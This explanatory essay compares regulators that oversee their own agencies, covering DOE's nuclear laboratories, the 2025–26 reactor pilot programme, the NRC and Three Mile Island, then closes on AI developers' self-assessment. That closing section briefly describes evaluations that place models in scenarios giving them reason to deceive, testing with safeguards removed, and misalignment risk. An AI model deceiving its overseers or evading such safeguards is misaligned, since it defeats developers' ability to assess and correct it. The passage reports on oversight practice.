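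The rest of the table is more reliable and explains much of the argument since 1997. Outside regulation would have been an extra expense if DOE kept supervising as before, but would roughly have paid for itself if DOE reduced its own role. DOE could therefore make outside regulation expensive by refusing to do so. GAO concluded that "philosophical opposition" had replaced missing data as the main obstacle.

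### The audits of 2003 and 2004

There was still no estimate of what it would cost to bring the laboratories up to the outside regulators' standards. In November 2002 DOE asked the laboratories to make their own, and they arrived at about $75 million for all ten. This figure is unrelated to the disputed $75 million for Berkeley's accelerators. The House Appropriations Committee called the laboratories' estimate crude because neither regulator had taken part.

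In February 2003 Congress told the NRC and OSHA to audit all ten science laboratories, with money from DOE. These audits were a much better test than the earlier trials because they covered every laboratory, not just volunteers. They started late and finished in 2004. According to the House Appropriations Committee, they identified safety deficiencies that would cost an estimated $56.6 million to correct. That was about 1.3 per cent of what DOE and its contractors spent on the laboratories in a year.

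The committee and DOE drew different conclusions from the audits. The committee thought self-regulation had let the backlog build up, because DOE could identify safety problems but was "unable or unwilling" to pay to fix them. A cost of $56.6 million is weak evidence of how dangerous the problems were, and many private employers have backlogs too. But a private employer that ignores OSHA's findings can expect a fine, while DOE could decide for itself how much to spend and when.

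In July 2003, before the audits were complete, the committee had proposed $25 million for repairs. Congress provided $10 million in the 2004 budget. DOE asked for nothing more the next year, explaining in its *FY 2005 Congressional Budget* that $10 million was enough for "the most significant health and safety issues". The committee was disappointed and recommended another $5 million. DOE again requested nothing for 2006.

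In a September memorandum, DOE (2004) reported that the laboratories had completed between 20 and 90 per cent of the work on the problems OSHA had found, and that all but two expected to finish by September 2005. DOE could therefore correct its faults after outsiders had identified them and Congress had provided some of the money, but it was not required to accept continued outside oversight.

### Why DOE kept its authority

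DOE said outside regulation was dropped because its costs were uncertain and its benefits unproven. This was reasonable in early 1999, after the experience with the enrichment plants. It had become less convincing by the middle of 2004, because the audits had led to an estimate of the repair costs and GAO had shown how outside regulation might pay for itself. The House committee concluded that DOE had no objection left except "a bureaucratic determination to preserve the Secretary's discretion". The committee had lost patience with DOE and was not a neutral judge, but its account fits the sequence of events better than DOE's.

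A more sympathetic explanation is that DOE could not easily have given up its own oversight. It would still have owned the laboratories, paid for accidents and answered to Congress when something went wrong. Officials in that position would want their own inspectors, so outside regulation would have meant paying for two sets. NASA had shown that an owner could rely mostly on outside regulators, but it had much less radioactive material.

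The proposal also lacked a determined supporter inside the government. Each of the three energy secretaries from 1993 to 1999 changed DOE's position. Neither the NRC nor OSHA was going to fight DOE for authority over its laboratories. The NRC was willing to take the work but did not seek it. It had its smallest staff in twenty years and insisted on new money. OSHA had no budget for more trials.

Only Congress could have ended the exemption, because it was written into law. The appropriations committees could order plans and pay for audits, but these did not change the law. A bill introduced in February 2005, H.R. 755, would have put the ten laboratories under the NRC and OSHA, but it never passed into law. In *External regulation at DOE labs* (2005), an internet forum thread where nuclear workers discussed the proposal, one who had taken part in the audits asked why several agencies should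 do the same job. There was little pressure from the wider public. An energy crisis had helped push through the split of the AEC in 1974, and the Safety Board was created after years of revelations about the weapons plants. Nothing comparable was happening at the science laboratories. The public had more reason to worry about the weapons sites, but arguments about national security made Congress wary of starting there.

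Congress had also found a compromise in its defence legislation for the 2003 fiscal year, which required DOE to write enforceable rules on worker safety. *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2005) set out DOE's revised proposal, and the rule followed in 2006. For the first time, DOE could fine its contractors for ordinary workplace hazards as well as for breaches of nuclear safety. Berkeley Lab told its employees that contractors would be penalised for breaking OSHA's safety regulations, and that any fine would leave less money for research. The power to fine contractors dealt with one of the main weaknesses that OSHA had found in 1990. But DOE would enforce the rule itself, so it would still decide whether to fine the contractors whose work it needed.

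## What happened when the department began approving private reactors itself?

Until 2025 DOE approved only a few reactors, all on government property, and a company that wanted to build one for itself sought approval from the NRC. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which directed the energy secretary to approve at least three experimental reactors under a new pilot programme. The goal was to start a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. The order also called for reactors outside the national laboratories and for quicker environmental reviews, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*.

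DOE announced its Reactor Pilot Program that June and chose eleven projects from ten companies in August. The companies pay for everything from design to decommissioning, as NAM's *Energy Dept Kicks Off Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program* notes. The program gave them the chance to start a reactor with DOE's approval instead of an NRC licence. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction begins. The order left a little over thirteen months for both design reviews and construction.

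### A contract instead of a licence

The law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains the legal basis. The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE authorise a reactor "under contract with and for the account of" the department, as long as it does not run as part of an electric utility system for industrial or commercial purposes. The 1974 Act left most of this exemption in place. DOE therefore contracts with each company, treats its reactor as a test reactor and approves it under DOE's own rules, even if it is outside the national laboratories.

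Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called this framework "legally dubious" and thinks it exists to get around the NRC's authority (Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*). The same group had questioned the AEC's witnesses about emergency cooling.

The wording of the two laws raises difficulties. It is hard to see how a reactor can be "for the account of" DOE when a private company pays for it and hopes to sell copies. The 1974 Act also gave the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors used to show that a design is fit for commercial use, and the companies describe their work in similar terms. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said its test had validated its supply chain and fuelling procedures "at commercial scale", according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026).

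A defender of the programme could argue that DOE has always approved research reactors, and that a company still needs an NRC licence before it can sell power commercially. This argument is reasonable for a small reactor that makes no electricity, but it would be weak if DOE also approved Aalo's next reactor in Idaho, which is supposed to power a data centre in 2027.

No outside body supervised DOE in its new role. The Safety Board's authority covers only defence facilities. About 30 DOE experts and about a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs. Each company had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The teams' members came from the secretary's office, the general counsel's office and the nuclear energy office, and reported directly to the secretary. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, an investigation for National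 Public Radio (NPR), pointed out that senior officials could use these teams to put pressure on the safety reviewers. The secretary was responsible both for meeting the President's deadline and for the reviews that might make him miss it. The President had set the start-up date before DOE had even chosen the companies, much as Lewis Strauss had announced the groundbreaking for the Fermi reactor in 1956 before the AEC had decided on its permit.

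### The rewritten orders

Meanwhile, safety staff, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, rewrote the DOE orders that would apply to the new reactors. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the rewritten orders in January 2026. DOE had already given them to the companies but had not told the public they existed. The new versions were about a third of the original length, a cut of more than 750 pages.

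| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep them "as low as reasonably achievable", even when already below the legal limit | No such duty |
| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer takes responsibility for understanding each one | No such engineer required |
| Radioactive discharges into sewers outside federal ownership | "Prohibited", with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
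| Protecting water supplies from radioactive discharges | Use the "best available technology" | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that keeps some of the manual's text |
| Security | Seven directives, more than 500 pages in all | One 23-page order |

DOE also cut its record-keeping requirements and raised the worker dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The new security order drops the detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Lyman thought it let companies "write their own ticket" on security, and he was especially worried because some of the designs use uranium enriched to higher levels, which thieves might want.

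Some of those 750 pages may have done little for safety, so a shorter rulebook is not necessarily weaker. But Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said changing "prohibited" or "must" to "should be" clearly loosens a rule. Two former NRC officials doubted the cuts would even help the companies. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, said detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said the old orders had also guided companies through other laws. A company that followed the new order on sewers might break the Clean Water Act without realising it.

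Experts disagreed most about the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, which both DOE and the NRC had applied for decades. Campbell said that without it, builders could use less concrete shielding and workers could do longer shifts, so costs would fall and some workers would receive higher doses. Huff thought the industry had often applied the principle too strictly and that DOE was right to reconsider it. Caffrey agreed that it cost money but did not think it had caused serious problems. The people rewriting the orders had begun removing the principle by August 2025, before Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the change in a memorandum in January 2026.

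DOE could do all this privately, including changing the rules on guarding enriched uranium, because its orders are internal directives, which it can change without the public comment that federal regulations require. That same January, DOE also wanted to drop some of its worker safety standards, including rules on welding, to help the pilot programme. Those standards are in federal regulations, so DOE had to publish its proposal and give the public a chance to object.

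DOE had always had this power, but it had normally put its orders in a public database. It published the new ones on its Idaho office's website about a month after Brumfiel's report, and told NPR so in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request. It said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety. But *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (NPR, 2026) reported that NPR's copies had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts. Huff, who supported some of the changes, asked why the public couldn't see rules DOE was already sharing with the companies. DOE has never given a good answer. If the new orders were as safe as the old ones, letting outsiders check them would have done DOE little harm.

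### The case for speed

DOE complained in its launch announcement, reproduced in BIC Magazine's *DOE announces new pathway to test advanced reactors*, that the federal government had "stymied" civil nuclear power for too long. The programme also had supporters outside the administration. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear non-profit, told ProPublica that developers had found it very difficult to build and test a new reactor in the United States, mostly because of licensing and a shortage of sites. Many of the NRC's rules are also designed for very large plants cooled by ordinary water. A rule on fence height may make no sense for an underground reactor, and a small reactor with modern controls may need fewer operators.

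The companies also had a commercial interest in looser radiation limits. Several want to make small reactors in factories and move them around the country, and thick shielding is heavy and expensive. The chief executive of Valar Atomics, a start-up in the pilot programme, has called limits on exposure a top barrier to the industry's growth. A DOE memorandum estimated that looser limits could save $1 million to $2 million in shielding on each Valar reactor. DOE staff also wrote in a "business case" that changing the dose rules could cut the cost of some reactors by up to 5 per cent. According to ProPublica, DOE was considering a fivefold increase in the limit on public exposure.

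The argument about fences is convincing, and few of the critics objected to it. The argument about doses is different, because the company saves the money while its neighbours receive the radiation. The effects of very low doses are hard to measure, so DOE might be right about the science. But ProPublica's sources said DOE had cut its own radiation health experts out of the discussion. DOE documents relied instead on a report from Idaho National Laboratory, compiled with the help of the AI system Claude. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, criticised the documents' case for new limits, saying "they fundamentally mistake the science". John Wagner, the laboratory's director and the report's lead author, replied that respected experts read the evidence differently and that he had meant to inform the debate, not settle it.

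Seth Cohen, a lawyer with no significant nuclear experience, was responsible for carrying out Trump's nuclear orders at DOE. ProPublica saw records of a meeting he led in Idaho in the summer of 2025. When staff brought up radiation from test sites, Cohen said that the companies were testing in Utah, where "like 70 people live". One official objected that there were lots of babies. Another joked that the people there had "been downwind before", as they were during the 1950s bomb tests. These remarks don't establish DOE's policy, but Cohen later became its chief counsel for nuclear policy.

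### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

DOE met its deadline. Antares Nuclear started its reactor on 4 June 2026 and Valar followed on 18 June. Deployable Energy started a third around the end of June, and Aalo started a fourth at 12.20 a.m. on 4 July. Wright announced that DOE had "surpassed" what Trump had asked for. Deployable belonged to a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, so the pilot programme itself reached three reactors only on 4 July, the last possible day.

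The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated the start-up of Valar's Ward 250, the first reactor it had authorised outside a national laboratory. The reactor stands in a tent-like building at a state-run research centre in the Utah desert and is designed to produce 250 kilowatts of heat, a tiny fraction of a commercial plant's output.

No accident appears to have come to light at any of the four, which is encouraging but weak evidence that DOE's reviews were good enough. Valar and Aalo both ran their reactors at "zero power", where the chain reaction sustains itself but gives off almost no heat. Such a test can confirm the calculations about the fuel and the controls. With so little heat to remove, it can't show whether a reactor would survive a loss of cooling, the kind of accident that worried the AEC's critics in 1972.

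DOE went further in March 2026, when it set up the Launch Pad to cover more kinds of nuclear technology, on both federal and private land. Thirteen projects from twelve companies joined in August, according to Patel (2026), *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*. Valar has applied for more than 9,000 acres of federal land in Utah, where it plans to build 456 reactors alongside data centres. It is not clear whether Valar will ask DOE or the NRC to approve them. nuclear-news' *Details emerge on Valar’s Utah plans* (2026), a repost from the American Nuclear Society's news service, observes that a campus of that size would hardly fit DOE's description of a test reactor.

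### What DOE's approval is worth at the NRC

A company that wants to sell electricity from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence. On the same day as the order on testing, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactor licences. It also required the NRC to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department had tested, in which it would review only new risks, not those that either department had already dealt with.

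A company with a new kind of reactor normally has to show through analysis, tests or a prototype that the reactor's safety features will work. Under a rule the NRC proposed on 2 April 2026 and issued in final form on 22 October, the company can now use a DOE approval to help show this. It has to explain how the approval meets each relevant NRC requirement, and how the commercial plant differs in design, location or hazards from the one DOE approved.

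The NRC received 136 comments on the proposal. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that oppose nuclear power, argued with several allies that it violated the Atomic Energy Act, the 1974 Act and two other laws. The final rule made it clearer that companies must still meet every NRC requirement (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said, "This is not a shortcut, this is not a compromise." He added that NRC reviews could be stricter than DOE's on the consequences of a severe accident and on natural hazards such as earthquakes. Lyman told Reuters that the NRC must keep making its own safety decisions because its licensing was "far more rigorous and transparent" than DOE's.

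On paper, the rule gives Lyman much of what he wanted, because it does not stop NRC engineers from checking DOE's work again. But the executive order discourages these checks, and they take time. The rule may also discourage developers from improving their designs. Orrick advises them to limit changes after DOE has approved a reactor, because they will have to justify each important difference to the NRC. A company that later thinks of a safer arrangement will therefore have a reason not to adopt it. Justice Douglas's warning in the Fermi case about the momentum of money already spent also applies here, because a developer can now come to the NRC with a finished reactor that DOE has approved.

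### The NRC's independence

How carefully the NRC checks DOE's work also depends on whether its staff feel free to disagree with the administration. In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The President's team said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". That is true of most departments, but Congress had created the NRC to be independent of the people promoting nuclear power. That September the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they opposed him, including over safety rules.

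The executive order also required the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026. ProPublica reported that the steering committee for this work included Cohen, a DOE official whose job was to get reactors built. He had told the meeting in Idaho to expect the NRC to do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen also handed out Valar hats at the NRC's offices, until its ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. The new regulations now go to a White House office for review, which ProPublica called unheard of for an independent regulator. The White House replied that a recent executive order requires this of every agency.

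The NRC also had about 500 fewer staff in June 2026 than two years earlier, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit published in September 2026. Politics does not explain all of this. Most of those who left had retired voluntarily, the nuclear industry was competing for the same engineers, and the NRC had not used the power Congress gave it in 2024 to hire people directly or pay them more. But hiring also fell, from nearly 350 people in the last year of Biden's term to nearly 60 in the first year of Trump's second, by ProPublica's count.

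Some of the changes at the NRC began before Trump and had support from both parties. Congress had ordered a new set of rules for advanced reactors in 2019, and in 2024 it told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Much of the evidence of interference comes from former or anonymous officials, and it concerns pressure and staffing rather than any particular unsafe reactor. But several of the critics want more nuclear power. Scott Morris, who spent 32 years at the NRC and voted for Trump twice, warned that political appointees were now senior enough to influence its decisions. Judi Greenwald, whose Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports faster licensing, wanted the administration to restore some of the agency's independence.

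A lawsuit could further reduce the NRC's authority. Texas, Utah and three companies, including Valar, argue that the Atomic Energy Act never required a federal licence for very small reactors, because these use too little nuclear material to threaten the public. According to E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, they blame a 1956 AEC rule that required a licence for every civilian power reactor, whatever its design. They want states to regulate very small reactors instead. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but Trump's appointees pushed the NRC to negotiate a settlement.

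The NRC is also handing some of its checks to the companies it regulates. Its inspectors have long run mock attacks on commercial nuclear plants to test the guards. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out these NRC-run drills by 2028 (Nuclear News, 2026). After that, each plant's owner will run the drills and the NRC will watch.

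## Does separating promotion from regulation improve safety?

The reformers' central assumption was that dangerous work would be safer under a regulator that did not also promote it. DOE's trials in the late 1990s could not test this, because the sites had volunteered and the fines were hypothetical. The NRC has provided a much longer test by regulating commercial reactors since 1975 without promoting them.

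### The NRC at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but a light in the control room misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency water. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

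President Carter appointed twelve people, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) expected the radiation to cause very few deaths from cancer, and quite possibly none, but it severely criticized the NRC. Despite the split of the AEC, the commission saw "some of the old promotional philosophy" in the NRC's practices, and thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One NRC commissioner called the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

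For example, the President's Commission reported that in 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. An industry association objected, and the change was still pending in 1979, when the lack of these instruments added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. The NRC had also licensed the plant 13 months before the accident with several safety questions unresolved. Under the two-step procedure inherited from the AEC, a company had usually spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars before the full safety review. The commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes, as Justice Douglas had warned in the Fermi case.

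Other failures had little to do with promotion. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut off emergency cooling during an incident, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his superiors to act, then went directly to two of the commissioners. They met him a week before the Three Mile Island accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at both plants, had urged his company to warn operators, but it had not sent them new instructions by then.

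Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that had dominated the AEC's hearings in 1972, and had paid much less attention to small leaks and control room operators. The AEC's critics had also worried mostly about large pipes, so independence alone would probably not have led the NRC to study small leaks and operators more closely.

The commission concluded that the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes". This is strong evidence that moving the AEC's regulators into a new agency was not enough, but much weaker evidence that the move did not help, because the NRC was only four years old and nobody knows how the AEC would have regulated the same plant.

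In the *Commission Recommendations*, Kemeny and his colleagues proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. They also wanted a committee of up to 15 people to monitor the regulator and the industry. The NRC still has five commissioners, but according to its *Our History*, it put much more emphasis on operator training, small equipment failures and emergency planning after the Three Mile Island accident. Complaints of leniency continued, and in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of leaving significant safety problems unresolved for years.

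### The complaint that a separate regulator is too cautious

Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes in favour of cheaper nuclear power, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that a regulator responsible only for safety has no reason to consider what people lose when a plant is late, expensive or never built, or the harm done by the coal they burn instead. When Devanney and his colleagues asked Indonesian regulators to weigh the hazards of coal against those of nuclear power, one replied that coal was not a nuclear regulator's concern.

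Devanney's best example is France. In the 1970s the regulator sat inside the industry ministry, and the state utility, Électricité de France, effectively set its own safety standards. By his account, France almost stopped using fossil fuels to make electricity, and its reactors harmed no member of the public. The government made the regulator fully independent only in 2006. Devanney says much the same of the plants that the AEC approved in the late 1960s, which produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated. He would prefer a market in which companies compensate the people they harm. But if a government agency has to decide how safe is safe enough, he wants the same agency to be responsible for supplying the power.

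France built a large nuclear industry without an independent regulator and avoided a disaster, but severe accidents are rare even where regulation is poor, so this record does not show that the arrangement was safe. France is also weak evidence that independent regulation slows construction, because by 2006 it already had most of the reactors it needed.

Japan is a harder case for Devanney. Its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the country built some 60 reactors, taking less than four years each on average. After a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan closed its other reactors and set up a separate regulator. Nobody can be sure that a separate regulator would have prevented the accident. But Devanney himself writes that if a government gives safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology and lose its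 benefits, which is close to what happened in Japan.

The American record also suggests that separation alone does not make a regulator too cautious. Four years after the split, the President's Commission still thought the NRC was too accommodating, so much of the NRC's later caution may have come from the Three Mile Island accident.

Both complaints can be true of the same agency. The commission found that the NRC's rules were so long and complex that companies focused on compliance rather than safety. It also found the NRC reluctant to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed. Rules like these can make new plants very expensive without reducing the danger from older ones.

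Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that redrawing an organisation chart does not change a regulator's incentives. He is right that reorganisation is not enough, but Congress can tell a separate regulator to consider costs without also giving it a product to promote. The President's Commission wanted the regulator to explain how it weighed safety against cost, and to favour the safer option unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Congress gave the NRC an instruction of this kind in 2024, when it told the agency not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

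### Do outside regulators control public agencies as well as companies?

Putting DOE under the NRC would have meant one part of the government regulating another. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) studied how well this works by comparing public and private facilities that do the same job under the same law. Its Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

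Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for state, year, facility size, past violations and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment. The table gives the gap in violations as a percentage of the average for all facilities.

| Outcome | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
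| Serious clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water violations that threaten health | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

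Konisky and Teodoro attribute these gaps to different incentives. A private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, whereas the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Fining a public body takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, a problem the Safety Board had also raised when it opposed outside regulation of DOE. A regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply, either. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam but then got an exemption from Congress.

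Some of the gaps are small. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, and public ownership raised that share by roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, since they often serve people that private companies won't serve.

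The study provides little evidence about federal agencies, because local governments owned most of the public facilities. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals. All the facilities also had outside regulators, so the results do not show whether public agencies would behave better or worse if they regulated themselves. They suggest that the NRC would have found DOE harder to discipline than a private utility. Licensing DOE's contractors instead of DOE itself might have avoided part of the problem, provided that DOE did not pay their fines.

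### Agencies with more than one mission

*Structured to Fail?*, Christopher Carrigan's 2012 doctoral thesis at Harvard, came closer to testing the reformers' assumption directly. It compared 144 federal agencies using scores that the White House budget office gave to more than a thousand programmes between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the part of the score that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

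The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average. The other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all, averaged 56.9. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and differences between government departments. Agencies that mixed other kinds of work, such as research and grants, mostly did no worse than the rest.

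This supports the reformers, but not quite for the reason they gave. The agencies' regulatory programmes scored almost the same as their other programmes, at 49.0 and 48.2, when they should have scored lower if the other missions had been crowding out regulation. Carrigan found some evidence that mixed missions confused the staff. In government surveys, 29 per cent of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent elsewhere.

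The scores are an imperfect measure of safety. An agency that does not want to slow down production may set itself an easy safety goal and meet it, so the equal scores do not rule out the bias that DOE's critics described. Only 11 of the agencies were solely regulators, too few for firm conclusions about them. George W. Bush's budget office also rated agencies with more conservative views higher, and a difference in outlook like the one between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points. Carrigan adjusted for this, but the political effect was larger than the one he was trying to measure.

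A follow-up, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to need conflicting stances towards the same people. DOE's operations offices fit this description, since they depended on the contractors they were supposed to police.

Carrigan also studied in detail the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore drilling sites to oil companies, collected revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Interior Department decided to break up the agency a month later, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts. The well was still leaking, and investigators had not yet established what had gone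 wrong. The timing shows that officials blamed the combined missions, or at least thought a reorganisation would satisfy the public, but it is not evidence that combining the missions caused the disaster.

In his 2017 book, based on his thesis, Carrigan argued that keeping conflicting missions in one agency can still be better than dividing them. An agency can reduce the conflict by separating the staff who work on each mission. The drilling agency had already done some of this, since its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and most of its offshore staff worked on the Gulf. Carrigan also argued that politicians and the public help set an agency's priorities. If so, people who wanted more oil would have put pressure on a separate safety regulator too.

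The best reason to keep two missions in one agency is that the people working on one need information held by the people working on the other. Carrigan develops this argument mathematically in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Critics said the Fed might set interest rates to hide the troubles of the banks it supervised. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set interest rates. Congress left supervision with the Fed under a new vice chairman, but moved consumer protection to a new bureau that the Fed could not overrule.

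### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The United States has a similar problem with research on dangerous germs. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that work with germs and toxins such as Ebola and anthrax. There were 276 such laboratories at the end of 2016. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the agriculture department, run the program together. Both agencies also have laboratories of this kind.

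In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. No one died or fell seriously ill. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) judged the programme by essentially the same five criteria GAO had applied to DOE in 2008, and found shortcomings on all of them, including independence.

The two agencies had tried to deal with the conflict by inspecting each other. In 2012 they agreed that the agriculture service would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of all the agriculture department's laboratories. But the agriculture service then led at least three inspections within its own department that year, including one of a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new agreement.

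There was also some evidence of favouritism. In an earlier report, GAO looked at cases in which laboratories had failed to kill a germ completely before treating it as harmless. The programme referred cases at various laboratories for investigation and possible punishment, but did not refer two that occurred at the health department in 2014. GAO blamed the lack of written criteria for such decisions. That may be the whole explanation, but without written criteria it is also easy to treat a colleague's mistake more gently.

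The programme's officials had good reasons for wanting to stay within the CDC. Their inspectors could consult its scientists about unfamiliar equipment and techniques, and could respond quickly to emergencies such as the anthrax shipments. CDC inspectors still helped inspect the CDC's own laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases than the agriculture service's inspectors did.

By 2020 the programme had carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. GAO reports that since December 2017 a joint procedure has required each agency to lead inspections of the other's laboratories, and that officials check this before and after every visit. The procedure is narrower than the 2015 agreement because it covers only laboratories the two agencies own, not others in their departments. In 2019 outside reviewers made eight more recommendations about the programme's independence. A senior official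 then told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks of the programme's structure. Such a board could warn about conflicts of interest, but the two agencies would still inspect the laboratories.

Having two agencies inspect each other is cheap and keeps experts readily available, but each agency knows the other will soon inspect it, which may make both more lenient. Britain assigns inspections to a separate health and safety agency.

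### What a separate regulator still needs

Separating promotion from regulation helps most when it gives people outside the project both the facts and the power to act on them. When DOE handed over most of its studies of nuclear workers' health, outside scientists gained access to the data. But the NRC's inspectors still depended heavily on the companies. The President's Commission noted that in 1978 GAO had found that they did little testing of their own at construction sites. Shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's main inspector completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

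If the new regulator answers to politicians who want the product badly enough, separation only moves the conflict between promotion and safety. The AEC's commissioners had to please a congressional committee that wanted more reactors, and since 2025 the NRC's commissioners have had to worry that the President might fire them. But two agencies can disagree in public more easily than two offices of the same agency. When the NRC disagreed with DOE about the trials of the 1990s, it could send Congress its own report.

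Splitting an agency also takes time. The Interior Department did not finish dividing its drilling agency until October 2011, almost 18 months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and France took decades to make its nuclear regulator independent. The loss of expertise is probably greatest when a technology is new and few people outside the promoting agency understand it. That was a good argument for keeping the AEC together in 1956. The United States, France and Japan all separated their regulators only after the industry had grown and there were more engineers to hire. But by then companies had built many of their reactors, and modifying a finished plant costs far more than changing its design before construction.

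## Who checks AI developers' assessments of their own systems?

No American agency licenses advanced AI models the way the NRC licenses commercial reactors. The company that builds a model decides which dangers to look for, tests for them, judges the results and chooses when to release it. A few outside organisations also examine the leading developers' work, but they mostly need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

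### From threshold to release

A developer usually starts with a written safety policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these policies that includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each policy names the abilities that the company considers dangerous and sets thresholds for them. A typical threshold is reached when a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, but it chose the threshold itself and can change it.

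Before a release, the company's staff test the model against these thresholds. They may give it long programming tasks, ask it about dangerous viruses, or put it in an invented situation where it has a reason to deceive them. They often test a version without the usual safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone got around those safeguards. The company then publishes the main results in a document called a system card.

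Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models together. The second, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it considered four kinds of risk. Two were rated worse than before, though neither rose above "low". One of these was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier.

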